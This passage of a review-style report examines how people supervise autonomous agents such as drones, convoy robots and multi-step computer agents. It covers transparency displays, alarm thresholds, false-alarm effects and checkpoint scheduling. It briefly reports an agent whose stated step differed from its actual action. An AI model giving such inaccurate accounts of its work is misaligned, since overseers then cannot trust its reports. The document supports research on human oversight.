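The shaded range map would have warned drone four's operator that the drone was running short of charge, but it couldn't have shown that the obstacle wasn't real. The console has to display the drone's reasons to show that. But reasons take longer to read than a shaded area, and they can be convincing even when they are wrong. Several experiments, mostly with simulated military vehicles, have measured how well people supervise an agent that shows its reasons without being asked.

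### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an interface can reveal about an agent:

- **Level 1** is what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For drone four, this would be "rerouting east".
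- **Level 2** is why the agent is doing it, including the constraints it took into account. This would be "obstacle on forward sensor, none on map".
- **Level 3** is what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain its predictions are. This might be "too little charge to get home after three minutes on this course".

The levels of the transparency model can stand alone, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another because nobody can understand a turn without first perceiving it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. This could work for drone four, because a forecast of a flat battery would justify calling it back whether or not the obstacle was real. But the drone would forecast a flat battery only if it calculated that the detour would be long. If it calculated that it would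 be past the obstacle in 20 seconds, the forecast would show no problem, and the operator would need the reason.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If a display shows that an agent is unreliable, its operator should trust it less. But an operator can rightly override the agent and still make the wrong correction, for example by canceling drone four's detour and then steering it into a mast. A simple count of overrides would not show this error.

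The model's developers expected more information to increase the operator's workload, because there would be more to read. They thought this might not happen if the agent saved the operator some other effort, for example by calculating a plan's chance of success.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with college students who gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. An agent suggested which vehicles to send and by what route, and the students reviewed its plans and chose one. The interface displayed either basic facts about the plans, the facts and the agent's reasons, or the facts, the reasons and the agent's predictions with their uncertainty.

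*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the group behind the model, reports the results. With the fullest display, participants performed best overall and were best at following the agent's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. They took no longer to respond and did not rate their workload higher.

The fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment couldn't show which of them helped. A follow-up led by Kimberly Stowers separated the two. Participants again did best when they had everything, including the uncertainty, and again reported no extra workload, but this time they responded significantly more slowly as the amount of information grew. The delay may depend partly on the layout, since the follow-up had moved most of this information from the map to a separate area below it,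 where reading it may have taken longer.

People may perform better with a display they like less. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface based on the same model, reports that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, but perceived usability seemed to fall. The experiment with explanations of a real estate tool found a similar gap between comfort and results.

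Another of the review's experiments comes closer to displaying reasons continuously. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. A panel of icons showed the robot's plans at a glance. Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's current state, and the next three added, in turn, its main motive (such as saving time), its predictions, and its uncertainty.

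Participants understood the robot's reasoning and foresaw its next actions better when the display included predictions than when it showed the motive but no predictions. The review reports no comparable gain from adding the motive alone, perhaps because a motive like "saving time" fits so many actions. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit, unlike in the planning experiment. The differences between the displays were modest, accounting for 6 to 10% of the variation in scores for understanding and trust.

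The participants' answers to questions about the robot show what they understood, but not whether they would have stopped it in time. The display did not yet have the controls that would let people correct the robot's priorities.

### How much reasoning to show a convoy supervisor

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which seeing more of an agent's reasoning did not always help. In the first, 60 participants each supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Over three missions of about 30 minutes, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, and the participants had to accept or reject each one. They also looked for threats in the vehicles' camera feeds and answered questions from a commander.

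Six of the suggestions were wrong. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, and the commander's messages confirmed whether those hazards were still there. If a hazard had cleared, the convoy should have stayed on its original route.

Wright and colleagues varied only RoboLeader's messages. One group of 20 people received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (a roadside bomb). A third group received both, plus the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report behind the reason. The second experiment repeated the three arrangements with 60 new people, but also showed them the hazards on the suggested route. Its longer messages listed the hazards on both routes and explained how RoboLeader had weighed them.

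| Average number of errors | No reason | Reason | Reason and report time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: good suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: good suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

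In the first experiment, a few words of explanation cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 54% to 19%. People who received the explanation took no longer to decide and did not reject significantly more good suggestions. The explanation contained nothing they couldn't have found out from the map and the commander's messages. It probably helped by naming the hazard just when they had to decide, which would have made it easier to recall whether the commander had reported it cleared.

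Adding the report time undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues had included it to encourage participants to judge the quality of the information. They suggest that it overwhelmed participants or left them unsure how to interpret it. The second explanation is more convincing, since a single number seems unlikely to overwhelm anyone. An hour-old report of a bomb might be current or out of date, and participants couldn't tell which from the message.

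The group that received only the reason made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader least. Its average trust was 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 62 in the group that also received the report time. Choosing between these two displays by the trust they produced would therefore have meant picking the worse one.

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency, but in the first experiment it may often have been caution. They had told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original. A participant who couldn't remember whether a hazard had cleared risked only a needless detour by accepting, but might have led the convoy into danger by rejecting. An ambiguous report time would have been another reason to accept.

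The agent's error rate also affects how much the reasons were worth. If RoboLeader had been wrong 10 times in 1,000 suggestions, instead of a third of the time, and people had behaved as they did in the experiment, the short reason would have prevented three or four needless detours. But if the small difference in rejected good suggestions was real, the short reason would also have led people to send the convoy toward a hazard about 20 more times. That difference could easily be due to chance, and people would probably treat a more reliable agent differently. Still, when the agent in an experiment is often wrong, a display that encourages people to reject its advice can look better than it would be in practice.

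In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference to either kind of error. Participants made about 13 of the 18 decisions correctly whichever message they received. Even without reasons, they accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than people in the first experiment, but they also rejected more than four times as many good ones. Once they could see hazards on the suggested route, accepting was no longer the obviously safe choice. The extra information seems to have made people more skeptical of RoboLeader but no better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones.

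The 2018 review suggests that reasons may have harmed people who scored as prone to complacency on a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. In the second experiment, these people rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the others when the messages included reasons, but not when the messages had none. This evidence is weak because a test of whether reasons affected the two groups differently found no significant difference, and one of the subgroups had only five members.

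### Whether workload rises

Workload mostly did not rise, contrary to expectations. Participants reported no significant increase in either planning experiment, either convoy experiment or the supply robot experiment. The review describes one exception, a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the classifier's sensors helped them classify more targets correctly, but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

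A finding of no significant increase in workload could mean that an experiment was too small to detect one. The second convoy experiment provides better evidence. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 67 without reasons, 63 with them, and 61 with reasons and report times. Given the spread of the ratings, a true increase of more than about four points is unlikely. Participants who received reasons also had smaller pupils on average, which usually indicates less mental effort.

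Reading a reason can save work as well as add it. An operator who reads "dense fog ahead" doesn't have to search the map for why the agent suggests turning. RoboLeader also made only about one suggestion every five minutes, so there were few explanations to read. An operator with six agents that gave reasons often would have much more to read.

People may also do worse on other tasks without rating their workload higher. In the second convoy experiment, people who received reasons and report times spotted 40 threats on average, compared with 48 among those who received only the reasons and 45 among those who received neither. The gap between 40 and 48 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and there was no such gap in the first experiment, so it may be due to chance. But the group that spotted the fewest threats also gave the lowest workload ratings. If the gap was real,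 these people had less attention to spare than their ratings suggested.

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, warn that constantly exposing all of a robot's information could overload people and make the system unusable. They propose letting users choose the level of detail. For a team of robots, the simplest level might treat the team as a single unit and display averages.

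Averages would save a lot of reading but could hide the robot that needs help. If five of six drones had 60% of their charge left and drone four had 30%, the console would show a healthy average of 55%. A summary for a supervisor should probably also show the worst case, or single out the drone that differs most from the others.

### Reasons that persuade

An operator may have information the agent lacks. The 2018 review gives the example of an agent that bases a plan on three constraints, while the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant. If the agent displays the constraints, the operator can tell it to ignore that one. An operator who couldn't see them might find nothing wrong with the plan.

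This works only if the operator has something to check the reason against. In the first convoy experiment, participants could compare RoboLeader's reason with the commander's messages. Drone four's operator has no commander to report that the sky is empty, so "obstacle on forward sensor" alone might reassure them enough that they don't open the camera feed.

Explanations can also make people follow an imperfect system more often, which may help or harm them. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. Telling them before the task which information the aid used made them follow its advice more often, and they performed better as a result. This information was also pushed to them, but it came in the instructions, so it took up no screen space or attention during the task.

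Following the advice more often raises average accuracy when the aid is more accurate than the person. Suppose an operator would be right 65% of the time alone and the aid is right 80% of the time. An operator who always follows the aid gains 15 percentage points but lets all of its mistakes through. Despite the higher average, this would be a poor result for a supervisor whose job is to catch those mistakes, and an experiment that reported only average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

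### Tasks that wait for the operator

The experiments on planning, the supply robot and the convoy compared displays that revealed more information with displays that revealed less. None included a group that could request the missing information. They therefore show the value of reasons to people who would otherwise have none, but not whether the reasons should appear without a request. Testing this would have been possible, because software developed for trained military staff in the same program as the planning experiments lets operators ask for the rationale behind a plan.

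Some researchers have studied how much control operators should have over what they see. Vered's students could choose which parts of an agent's reasoning to open, but the study compared this with a slow, fixed sequence. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues examined whether people who manage uninhabited vehicles should choose the level of transparency themselves. This is closer to pull access, though choosing how much to see isn't quite the same as deciding whether to question a particular turn.

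The convoy experiments also removed most of the time pressure a supervisor would face. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, and everyone in the first experiment did. The simulation then paused until they had decided. In the second experiment, decisions took about 11 seconds without reasons and 12.5 with them. A real convoy traveling at 10 meters per second would cover about 17 meters in the extra time, which would seldom matter. But a longer explanation, or several suggestions at once, could take up much more of the time available to intervene, and a paused simulation can't measure the effect of that delay.

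People working with RoboLeader also knew they had something to judge whenever it made a suggestion. In an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship navigators had to interpret what a collision-avoidance system showed them, so they too had a reason to look. Drone four, by contrast, turns without asking for approval, so no request prompts anyone to look.

The convoy task could test push against pull if RoboLeader carried out its detours unless the operator stopped them, and the convoy kept moving in the meantime. Half the operators would see RoboLeader's reasons automatically, and the other half would have to press a button to see them.

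## How an agent can decide when to speak up

A notice from drone four's software could have prompted the operator to question the turn, as long as the software could tell which of the drone's many turns to flag.

### What sets off a notice

The simplest scheme is a list of conditions that designers write in advance. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) adds such a list to a programming language for agents. Each condition has a task, such as sending someone a message, which the agent takes on when its stored beliefs meet the condition.

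In one example, a drone that fetches objects lands and parks itself if its engine malfunctions. The belief "parked" then triggers a rule that makes it send its GPS coordinates to a human teammate, who can collect the drone. Because the rules are explicit, designers can check them with software that explores the states the agent could get into.

The drone reports only what is on the list. In the same example, a drone with a faulty sensor flies back to base, and no rule sends a message about it. Such a rule would take one line, but it would work only if the drone believed its sensor was faulty. Drone four had no such belief, and somebody would have had to think beforehand of a rule for when the sensor and map disagree.

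An agent can also report that it has too little information. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a decision aid that notifies its user when it lacks the data to recommend anything. Such a notice would help with a camera that had gone blank, but not with the dirty sensor, which still delivered plenty of data.

A message's content matters as much as its trigger. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. For example, "Obstacle on forward sensor, none on map: check camera within two minutes" gives the operator an action and a deadline, while "Anomaly on drone four" gives neither.

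### Weighing the interruption

Some true and relevant messages aren't worth an interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to decide when to act, using LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. The user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, each of which is given a value. The program acts when acting has a higher average value, weighted by the probabilities, than doing nothing.

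A simpler version works for notices to a supervisor. Let p be the probability that the operator's help is needed, B the loss that a notice would avoid if it is, and C the cost of the interruption, which the operator pays either way. Staying silent loses p × B on average, so the agent should send the notice when

p × B > C

or, put differently, when p is greater than C/B. If a notice takes 30 seconds of the operator's attention and catching a fault saves 10 minutes, the threshold is 30/600, or 5%. An agent that is 90% sure that nothing is wrong should therefore still speak up.

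Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for speaking up, and that missing help does more harm when the user is rushed, which lowers it. An operator in an emergency is usually both absorbed and rushed, so the two effects can cancel out. If an interruption then takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, but a missed fault loses 40 minutes instead of 10, the threshold is still 5%. Staying silent whenever the operator is busy is therefore a poor rule for an agent that may be causing the emergency.

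LookOut could also ask the user whether they wanted an appointment. It did this at middling probabilities, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment only when it was more confident. Asking is less annoying than opening the calendar when the user doesn't want an appointment, but less useful when they do. A drone could similarly continue its detour when the detour is probably sound, consult the operator when it might be mistaken, and return to its route by itself when the evidence of a mistake is overwhelming.

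All this depends on a reasonable estimate of p. LookOut's designers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, but a drone's designers may have only a few real faults to train on.

### Why most notices about rare faults are false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 10 of them wrong. A detector that catches 90% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would raise 9 correct notices and about 49 false ones, so only about 15% of its notices would be correct. Sound steps outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on sound steps makes most of the notices false.

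By the rule, the notices are still worth sending, because 15% of them catch a mistake, well above the 5% threshold. Reading all 58 takes 29 minutes and the 9 catches save 90 minutes, a net gain of about an hour. With the same detector, the notices would save barely more time than they take to read if the agent made 3 mistakes in 1,000 steps, and with 2 they would waste time.

Real alarms can be wrong much more often. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts from a system in West Africa that warns controllers when aircraft get too close to each other. Experts judged 313 of them false. Even these alerts could pass the test if a real one prevents harm more than about 160 times as great as the harm of an interruption, and a collision between airliners is far worse than that. But this assumes that controllers keep responding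 to alerts as they did to the first one.

### When operators stop responding

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested that assumption in four experiments with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When it showed a red light, they could send the container back for rework or let it pass, but they could not check whether the alarm was right.

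The researchers varied how often containers were faulty, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, and told each participant the figures after a practice round. By the end, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while people whose alarms were true at least 70% of the time responded to nearly all. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Researchers call this loss of response after many false alarms the "cry-wolf" effect.

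Participants had good reason to stop responding. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the mistake was a needless rework or a missed fault. Responding therefore improved their expected score only if more than half the alarms were true. The experiment shows that people stop responding when it doesn't improve their score. It can't show that they would ignore notices that are true 15% of the time when missing a fault is 20 times as bad as checking, because the threshold for responding would then be about 5%.

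The next experiment gave 80 students a way to check each container, which took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. Hardly anyone ignored the alarms now. Even when only 10% were true, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. The checks took time from the other task, and students in the groups where at most half the alarms were true completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the length of a check made little difference; only three of another 60 students ignored most of their alarms. In the fourth experiment, the workload from an additional task did affect the result.

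Air traffic controllers can also check an alert, because they can see the aircraft on radar. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied 497 alerts from real operations at five facilities, 47% of them false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They had often acted before the alert sounded, so perhaps they didn't depend on it much. This is encouraging for alarms that are right about half the time, but it is weak evidence about alarms that are right 15% of the time, let alone 1%.

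Notices save less time if operators ignore most of them. If operators heed only 16% of notices, the pessimistic figure, and dismissing one takes 5 seconds, the average notice takes about 9 seconds of attention. A notice about a real fault then saves only 96 seconds on average, and the threshold for sending a notice rises to about 9%. The 58 notices still meet that threshold, but their net benefit falls from about an hour to about six minutes, and the operator misses seven or eight of the nine faults that the detector caught.

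A false notice takes 30 seconds of the operator's time and makes them slightly less likely to read the next one. The simple rule leaves out this second effect because it is applied to each notice separately. Agents should therefore probably hold back some notices that the rule would narrowly allow. They should also make the remaining ones easy to check, for example with a link that opens the camera feed.

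### Notices that state how likely a fault is

Many alarms indicate only that something may be wrong. David Woods described the resulting paradox in a 1995 paper on alarms as a way of directing attention. Sarter (2005), in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, explains that an uninformative signal makes people stop their work and investigate just to decide whether they should have stopped. For example, a drone operator who sees "check drone four" while handling drone two has to leave drone two to find out whether the switch was worthwhile.

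An experiment by Ho and colleagues, which Sarter summarizes, compared push and pull access to information about waiting tasks. Forty-eight people did a visually demanding air traffic control task while other tasks waited. One group got no advance information about the waiting tasks, another could request information about how urgent they were and which sense they would occupy, and a third received it automatically. People who could request the information valued it and looked it up quickly, but those who received it automatically did better at controlling traffic. A few words about urgency are so quick to read that asking for them may take more effort than they save.

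A likelihood alarm shows how likely the system thinks a failure is, for example by describing it as possible, probable or certain. According to Sarter, such alarms are better than on-off alarms at helping operators under high workload decide whether and when to break off a task. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, also describe research in which three-stage alarms showed potential to reduce the problems of on-off alarms.

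Grading would help with the 58 notices too. Suppose the detector's 17 strongest signals include 7 of the real faults, and the other 41 include only 2. The weaker signals are then right slightly less than 5% of the time, which the overall figure of 15% concealed. On paper, dropping them makes almost no difference. But if operators respond to more notices when more of them are true, it makes a large one:

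| | All 58 notices | Strongest 17 only |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are real | 15% | 41% |
| Net time saved if the operator answers all of them | about 61 minutes | about 62 minutes |
| Assumed share answered after many false alarms | 16% | 60% |
| Net time saved at that rate | about 6 minutes | about 36 minutes |

The 60% is a guess, and the two faults among the weaker signals might be the ones that matter. But the agent doesn't have to discard the weaker signals. In one of LookOut's settings, a red check mark appeared on the program's icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and users could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. A drone console could mark weak suspicions in the same way, so the operator could ask about them in a quiet moment.

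More notices don't necessarily annoy people if each notice's strength matches the danger. In a driving simulator study (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004; also reported by Sarter), collision warnings that grew stronger with the danger gave drivers a larger safety margin. Drivers trusted these warnings more and responded inappropriately to fewer false ones. They received more warnings in total but seemed no more annoyed.

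### Waiting for a better moment

An interruption is less disruptive between tasks than in the middle of one, so an agent can reduce C by waiting. LookOut's users preferred to read a message before accepting help with it, and longer messages took more time to read, up to a point. Horvitz fitted an S-shaped curve to these reading times, and LookOut used the curve to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also learn an individual user's habits. If the user ignored its question, LookOut withdrew it after a while, waiting longer if it had estimated that the user was likely to want help.

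An email assistant can wait for a pause, or withdraw an unanswered notice, because the meeting will still need scheduling in ten minutes. A supervised agent has to set a deadline for interrupting. If drone four's operator has three minutes and needs 45 seconds to open the camera feed, judge the picture and call the drone back, the agent can wait up to two and a quarter minutes for a pause in the operator's other work. After that it has to interrupt. In practice it should send the notice sooner, since the operator may not see it at once. It also shouldn't withdraw the notice if the operator doesn't answer. Sarter suggests using graded signals to show people that a postponed task is becoming more urgent, so the notice could start as a small mark and become more prominent as the battery drains.

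Waiting doesn't help when many things go wrong at once. Stanton and colleagues write in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that a major incident at a nuclear power station may set off 50 to 300 alarms a minute. An operator who needs 30 seconds for each can handle only two a minute. Each alarm might pass the test p × B > C, but the operator could still read almost none of them. C then has to include the harm of keeping the operator from a more important notice, so the system must rank or combine its messages before sending any. HSE reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the accident there.

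### Explaining what the operator doesn't expect

An agent can also speak up when its behavior is likely to surprise people, whether or not it suspects a fault. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for robots that advise a human teammate. Robot designers typically use value-of-information theory to decide when a machine should ask a person a question. This method uses it to decide when the robot should volunteer an explanation.

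They tested it in a computer game in which a player searches a maze for buried treasure. Drones scan the maze with unreliable sensors and keep updating the path they recommend. When the path changes, the software calculates two quantities. D is the difference between the reward that the system expects from the new path and the reward that the player expects from their own plan. T measures how far the two paths diverge, and squares near the player count for more. The value of an explanation is then

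V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

where designers choose the four weights to suit the task. The drones explain themselves when V exceeds the cost of interrupting. A large difference in either quantity can therefore be enough, and so can a moderate difference in both. The software can't observe what the player expects, so it assumes that the player still has the last recommendation in mind.

Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recordings of the game and rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the moments chosen by the method averaged 4.16, compared with 2.74 for an explanation every four turns and 2.34 for one every turn. The method and the four-turn schedule each gave five explanations, so the method's advantage over that schedule came from choosing better moments. However, the raters were not searching the maze themselves, and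 nobody measured whether better timing improved decisions.

A larger study, with 91 players, used the method's timing throughout and varied the content of the explanations. Some players learned the expected result of the new path, such as how many treasures it would yield compared with the old one. They followed 83% of the recommendations and found 8.9 treasures on average. Others saw the evidence for the new path, shown as changed probabilities on the map. They followed 73% and found 7.4. A control group without explanations followed 71% and found 6.3.

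For someone supervising drone four, the evidence would probably be the better choice, despite these scores. The game's drones gave good advice, so following it helped players. Luebbers and colleagues warn that explanations based on results leave little room for doubt and could lead people to over-rely on a robot that gives bad advice. When an explanation appeared, players who saw the evidence spent longer on their moves (2.9 seconds versus 1.7 seconds), and a supervisor looking for mistakes needs that extra time to think.

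In the survey, the method would have made drone four explain its turn, because the turn departed from the planned route. The drone wouldn't have needed to detect a fault in its own sensor, which is an advantage over a fault detector. But every detour around a mast also departs from the route, so the operator would get an explanation for each one. And if a drone failed to detect a mast and flew straight at it, its path would match the operator's expectations, so it would send no explanation.

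### Faults that the agent doesn't detect

An agent cannot report a fault that it doesn't detect, whatever the threshold. Lowering the threshold helps with faults that leave at least a weak signal. But if the detector cannot distinguish a faulty step from a sound one, p is equally low for both. A threshold low enough to flag the faulty step would then also flag nearly every sound one, and the operator would again have to read a console that prints a line for every turn.

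Notices can make such faults harder to catch, because people may take silence to mean that all is well. In Manzey's first experiment, some participants had an alarm system whose green light was wrong about one time in seven, and they still let nearly all the green-lit containers pass. This was sensible, because they had no way to check. When people could check, they responded to quite small differences in the error rate, and relied on the green light noticeably less when it was wrong 7% of the time than when it was wrong 2% of the time. But those participants knew the error rates. A drone operator seldom knows how often silence hides a fault, since an undetected fault may become apparent only when a drone fails to return.

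Designers can narrow the gap with detectors that use independent data, such as the map, or with programs that check whether a robot's assumptions still hold. Both cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. A check planned in advance can catch other failures, because it happens whether or not the agent has detected a problem.

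## How to schedule pauses for a human check

A checkpoint, or planned pause for a human check, would have helped with drone four even though its software registered no fault. If each drone had hovered every two minutes until the operator approved its course, the operator would have had a reason to examine the detour with at least a minute left. But all six drones would have stopped repeatedly, and nearly all the stops would have revealed no problem.

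*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often to pause AI software agents that carry out multi-step computer tasks. Horvitz's rule weighs one interruption at a time, but in a long task each check also determines how much work the next one has to cover.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each, including booking travel, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. In four of the five tasks, people checked the work only after the agent had finished.

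Most people followed the same pattern. They checked whether the final screen matched what they had asked for (confirmation). If it didn't, they went through the recorded steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one (diagnosis). Then they told the agent what to do instead and waited while it redid the task from that step on (correction). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

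The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. In a travel task, the activity list showed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. Someone who read only the agent's account would have missed the error, so a checkpoint needs to show the state of the work as well as the agent's reasoning.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. But one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

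### The expected time between checks

The model looks for the schedule that takes the least time on average. Each step has its own probability of success, and after one step fails, everything that follows counts as wrong until someone fixes it. Suppose the operator has verified the work up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time to finish the task is

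T(i, j) = c + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

where:

- c is the time to confirm the work at a checkpoint, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, f the time to correct the agent, and r the time to redo one step.
- S is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j succeeds, which is the product of their success probabilities.
- F(m) is the probability that the first error comes at step m. The sum covers every m from i + 1 to j.
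- V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j if the operator follows the best schedule from there.

The operator always spends c. If the whole stretch is right, the task continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the operator inspects every step up to m and corrects the agent, which redoes steps m to j. The operator then continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the task because that run takes the same time under any schedule.

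Each V depends on the ones after it, so the program starts at the end, where V is zero, and works backward. One step before the end, the only choice is to check after the last step. Two steps before the end, there are two choices, and so on. At each point, the program keeps the choice with the lowest expected time. Zhou and colleagues leave f out of this search because every error needs correcting no matter when the checks happen.

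### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and c, d and r are all 1 unit of time. Take the second step first, with the first already verified. The operator spends 1 unit confirming the result. If it is wrong, diagnosing and redoing the step take 1 unit each, and the operator is back in the same position:

V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1))

So 0.8 × V(1) = 1.4, and V(1) = 1.75. Checking after each step means doing this twice, which costs 3.5 units.

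Now suppose the operator checks only at the end, at an expected cost of E. There is a 20% chance that the first step is wrong. The operator then inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task is back at the start. There is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the first step is right and the second wrong. In that case, the operator inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the second step still needs verifying, which costs 1.75:

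E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75)

So 0.8 × E = 2.36, and E = 2.95. Checking only at the end is cheaper.

With a 50% chance of success per step, the order reverses. V(1) becomes 1 + 0.5 × (2 + V(1)), or 4, so checking after each step costs 8. Checking only at the end costs

E = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + E) + 0.25 × (3 + 4)

so 0.5 × E = 4.25, and E = 8.5. The two plans cost the same when each step succeeds about 62% of the time.

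These figures assume that the operator keeps to one plan. The full formula lets the operator switch to the better plan after an error. This lowers the worse plan's figure slightly, from 3.5 to 3.39 in one case and from 8.5 to 8.25 in the other, but doesn't change which plan is better.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules with 48 people, using simulated agents whose speed and errors the researchers could control. The agents filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 or played Overcooked in 16. Each participant did every task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content but an error in the same place.

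Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a check only at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The time saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error. In a run without one, extra checks can only add time. If they add 20 seconds to those runs and save 36 seconds in runs with an error, they save time on average only when more than 36% of runs contain an error. The success rates that Zhou and colleagues used in the model imply an error in about two thirds of runs, so the average saving would be roughly 18 seconds.

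Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, and this waiting made up 78% of the total time. An operator with other tasks would care more about how much attention the checks take. Each intermediate confirmation took 38% less time than a final one, but even two of them take 24% longer than a single final confirmation. That adds about 7 seconds here, while faster diagnosis saved only about 4 seconds. By this rough estimate, the checkpoints reduced waiting but took slightly more of people's attention.

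The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position when all steps are equally reliable. In simulations of the same three tasks, randomly placed checks did nearly as well as the model's schedule, as long as there were about as many. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a task less reliable than the rest, the model's schedule placed more checks there.

### Better agents and longer tasks

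Zhou and colleagues set the success rates in the experiment at 87.5% to 93% per step so that about a third of tasks would finish without an error, in line with older results on benchmarks such as OSWorld. These rates are inputs to the model and don't describe current agents. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on a version that also assesses progress through each task.

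The model schedules fewer checks as agents improve. In a 16-step image-editing task, it places one after nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, but only one at the end when they succeed 99% of the time.

Human checks become useful again on longer tasks, because the agent is more likely to make an error along the way. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on these tasks, with partial credit, and takes about 40 minutes for each. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 16 steps without an error 85% of the time, but 250 steps only 8% of the time.

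A rough version of the model shows how far apart the checks should be. If each step has a small probability q of going wrong, a stretch of n steps contains an error with a probability of about nq. On average the error is halfway through, so diagnosing and redoing take about n(d + r)/2. The cost per step is then c/n + qn(d + r)/2, which is lowest when

n = √(2c / (q(d + r)))

In the image-editing simulation, confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 seconds, and redoing a step took 10 seconds. With an error rate of 1% per step, the best interval between checks is about 12 steps, which means about 20 checks in a 250-step task. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same task still needs about six checks.

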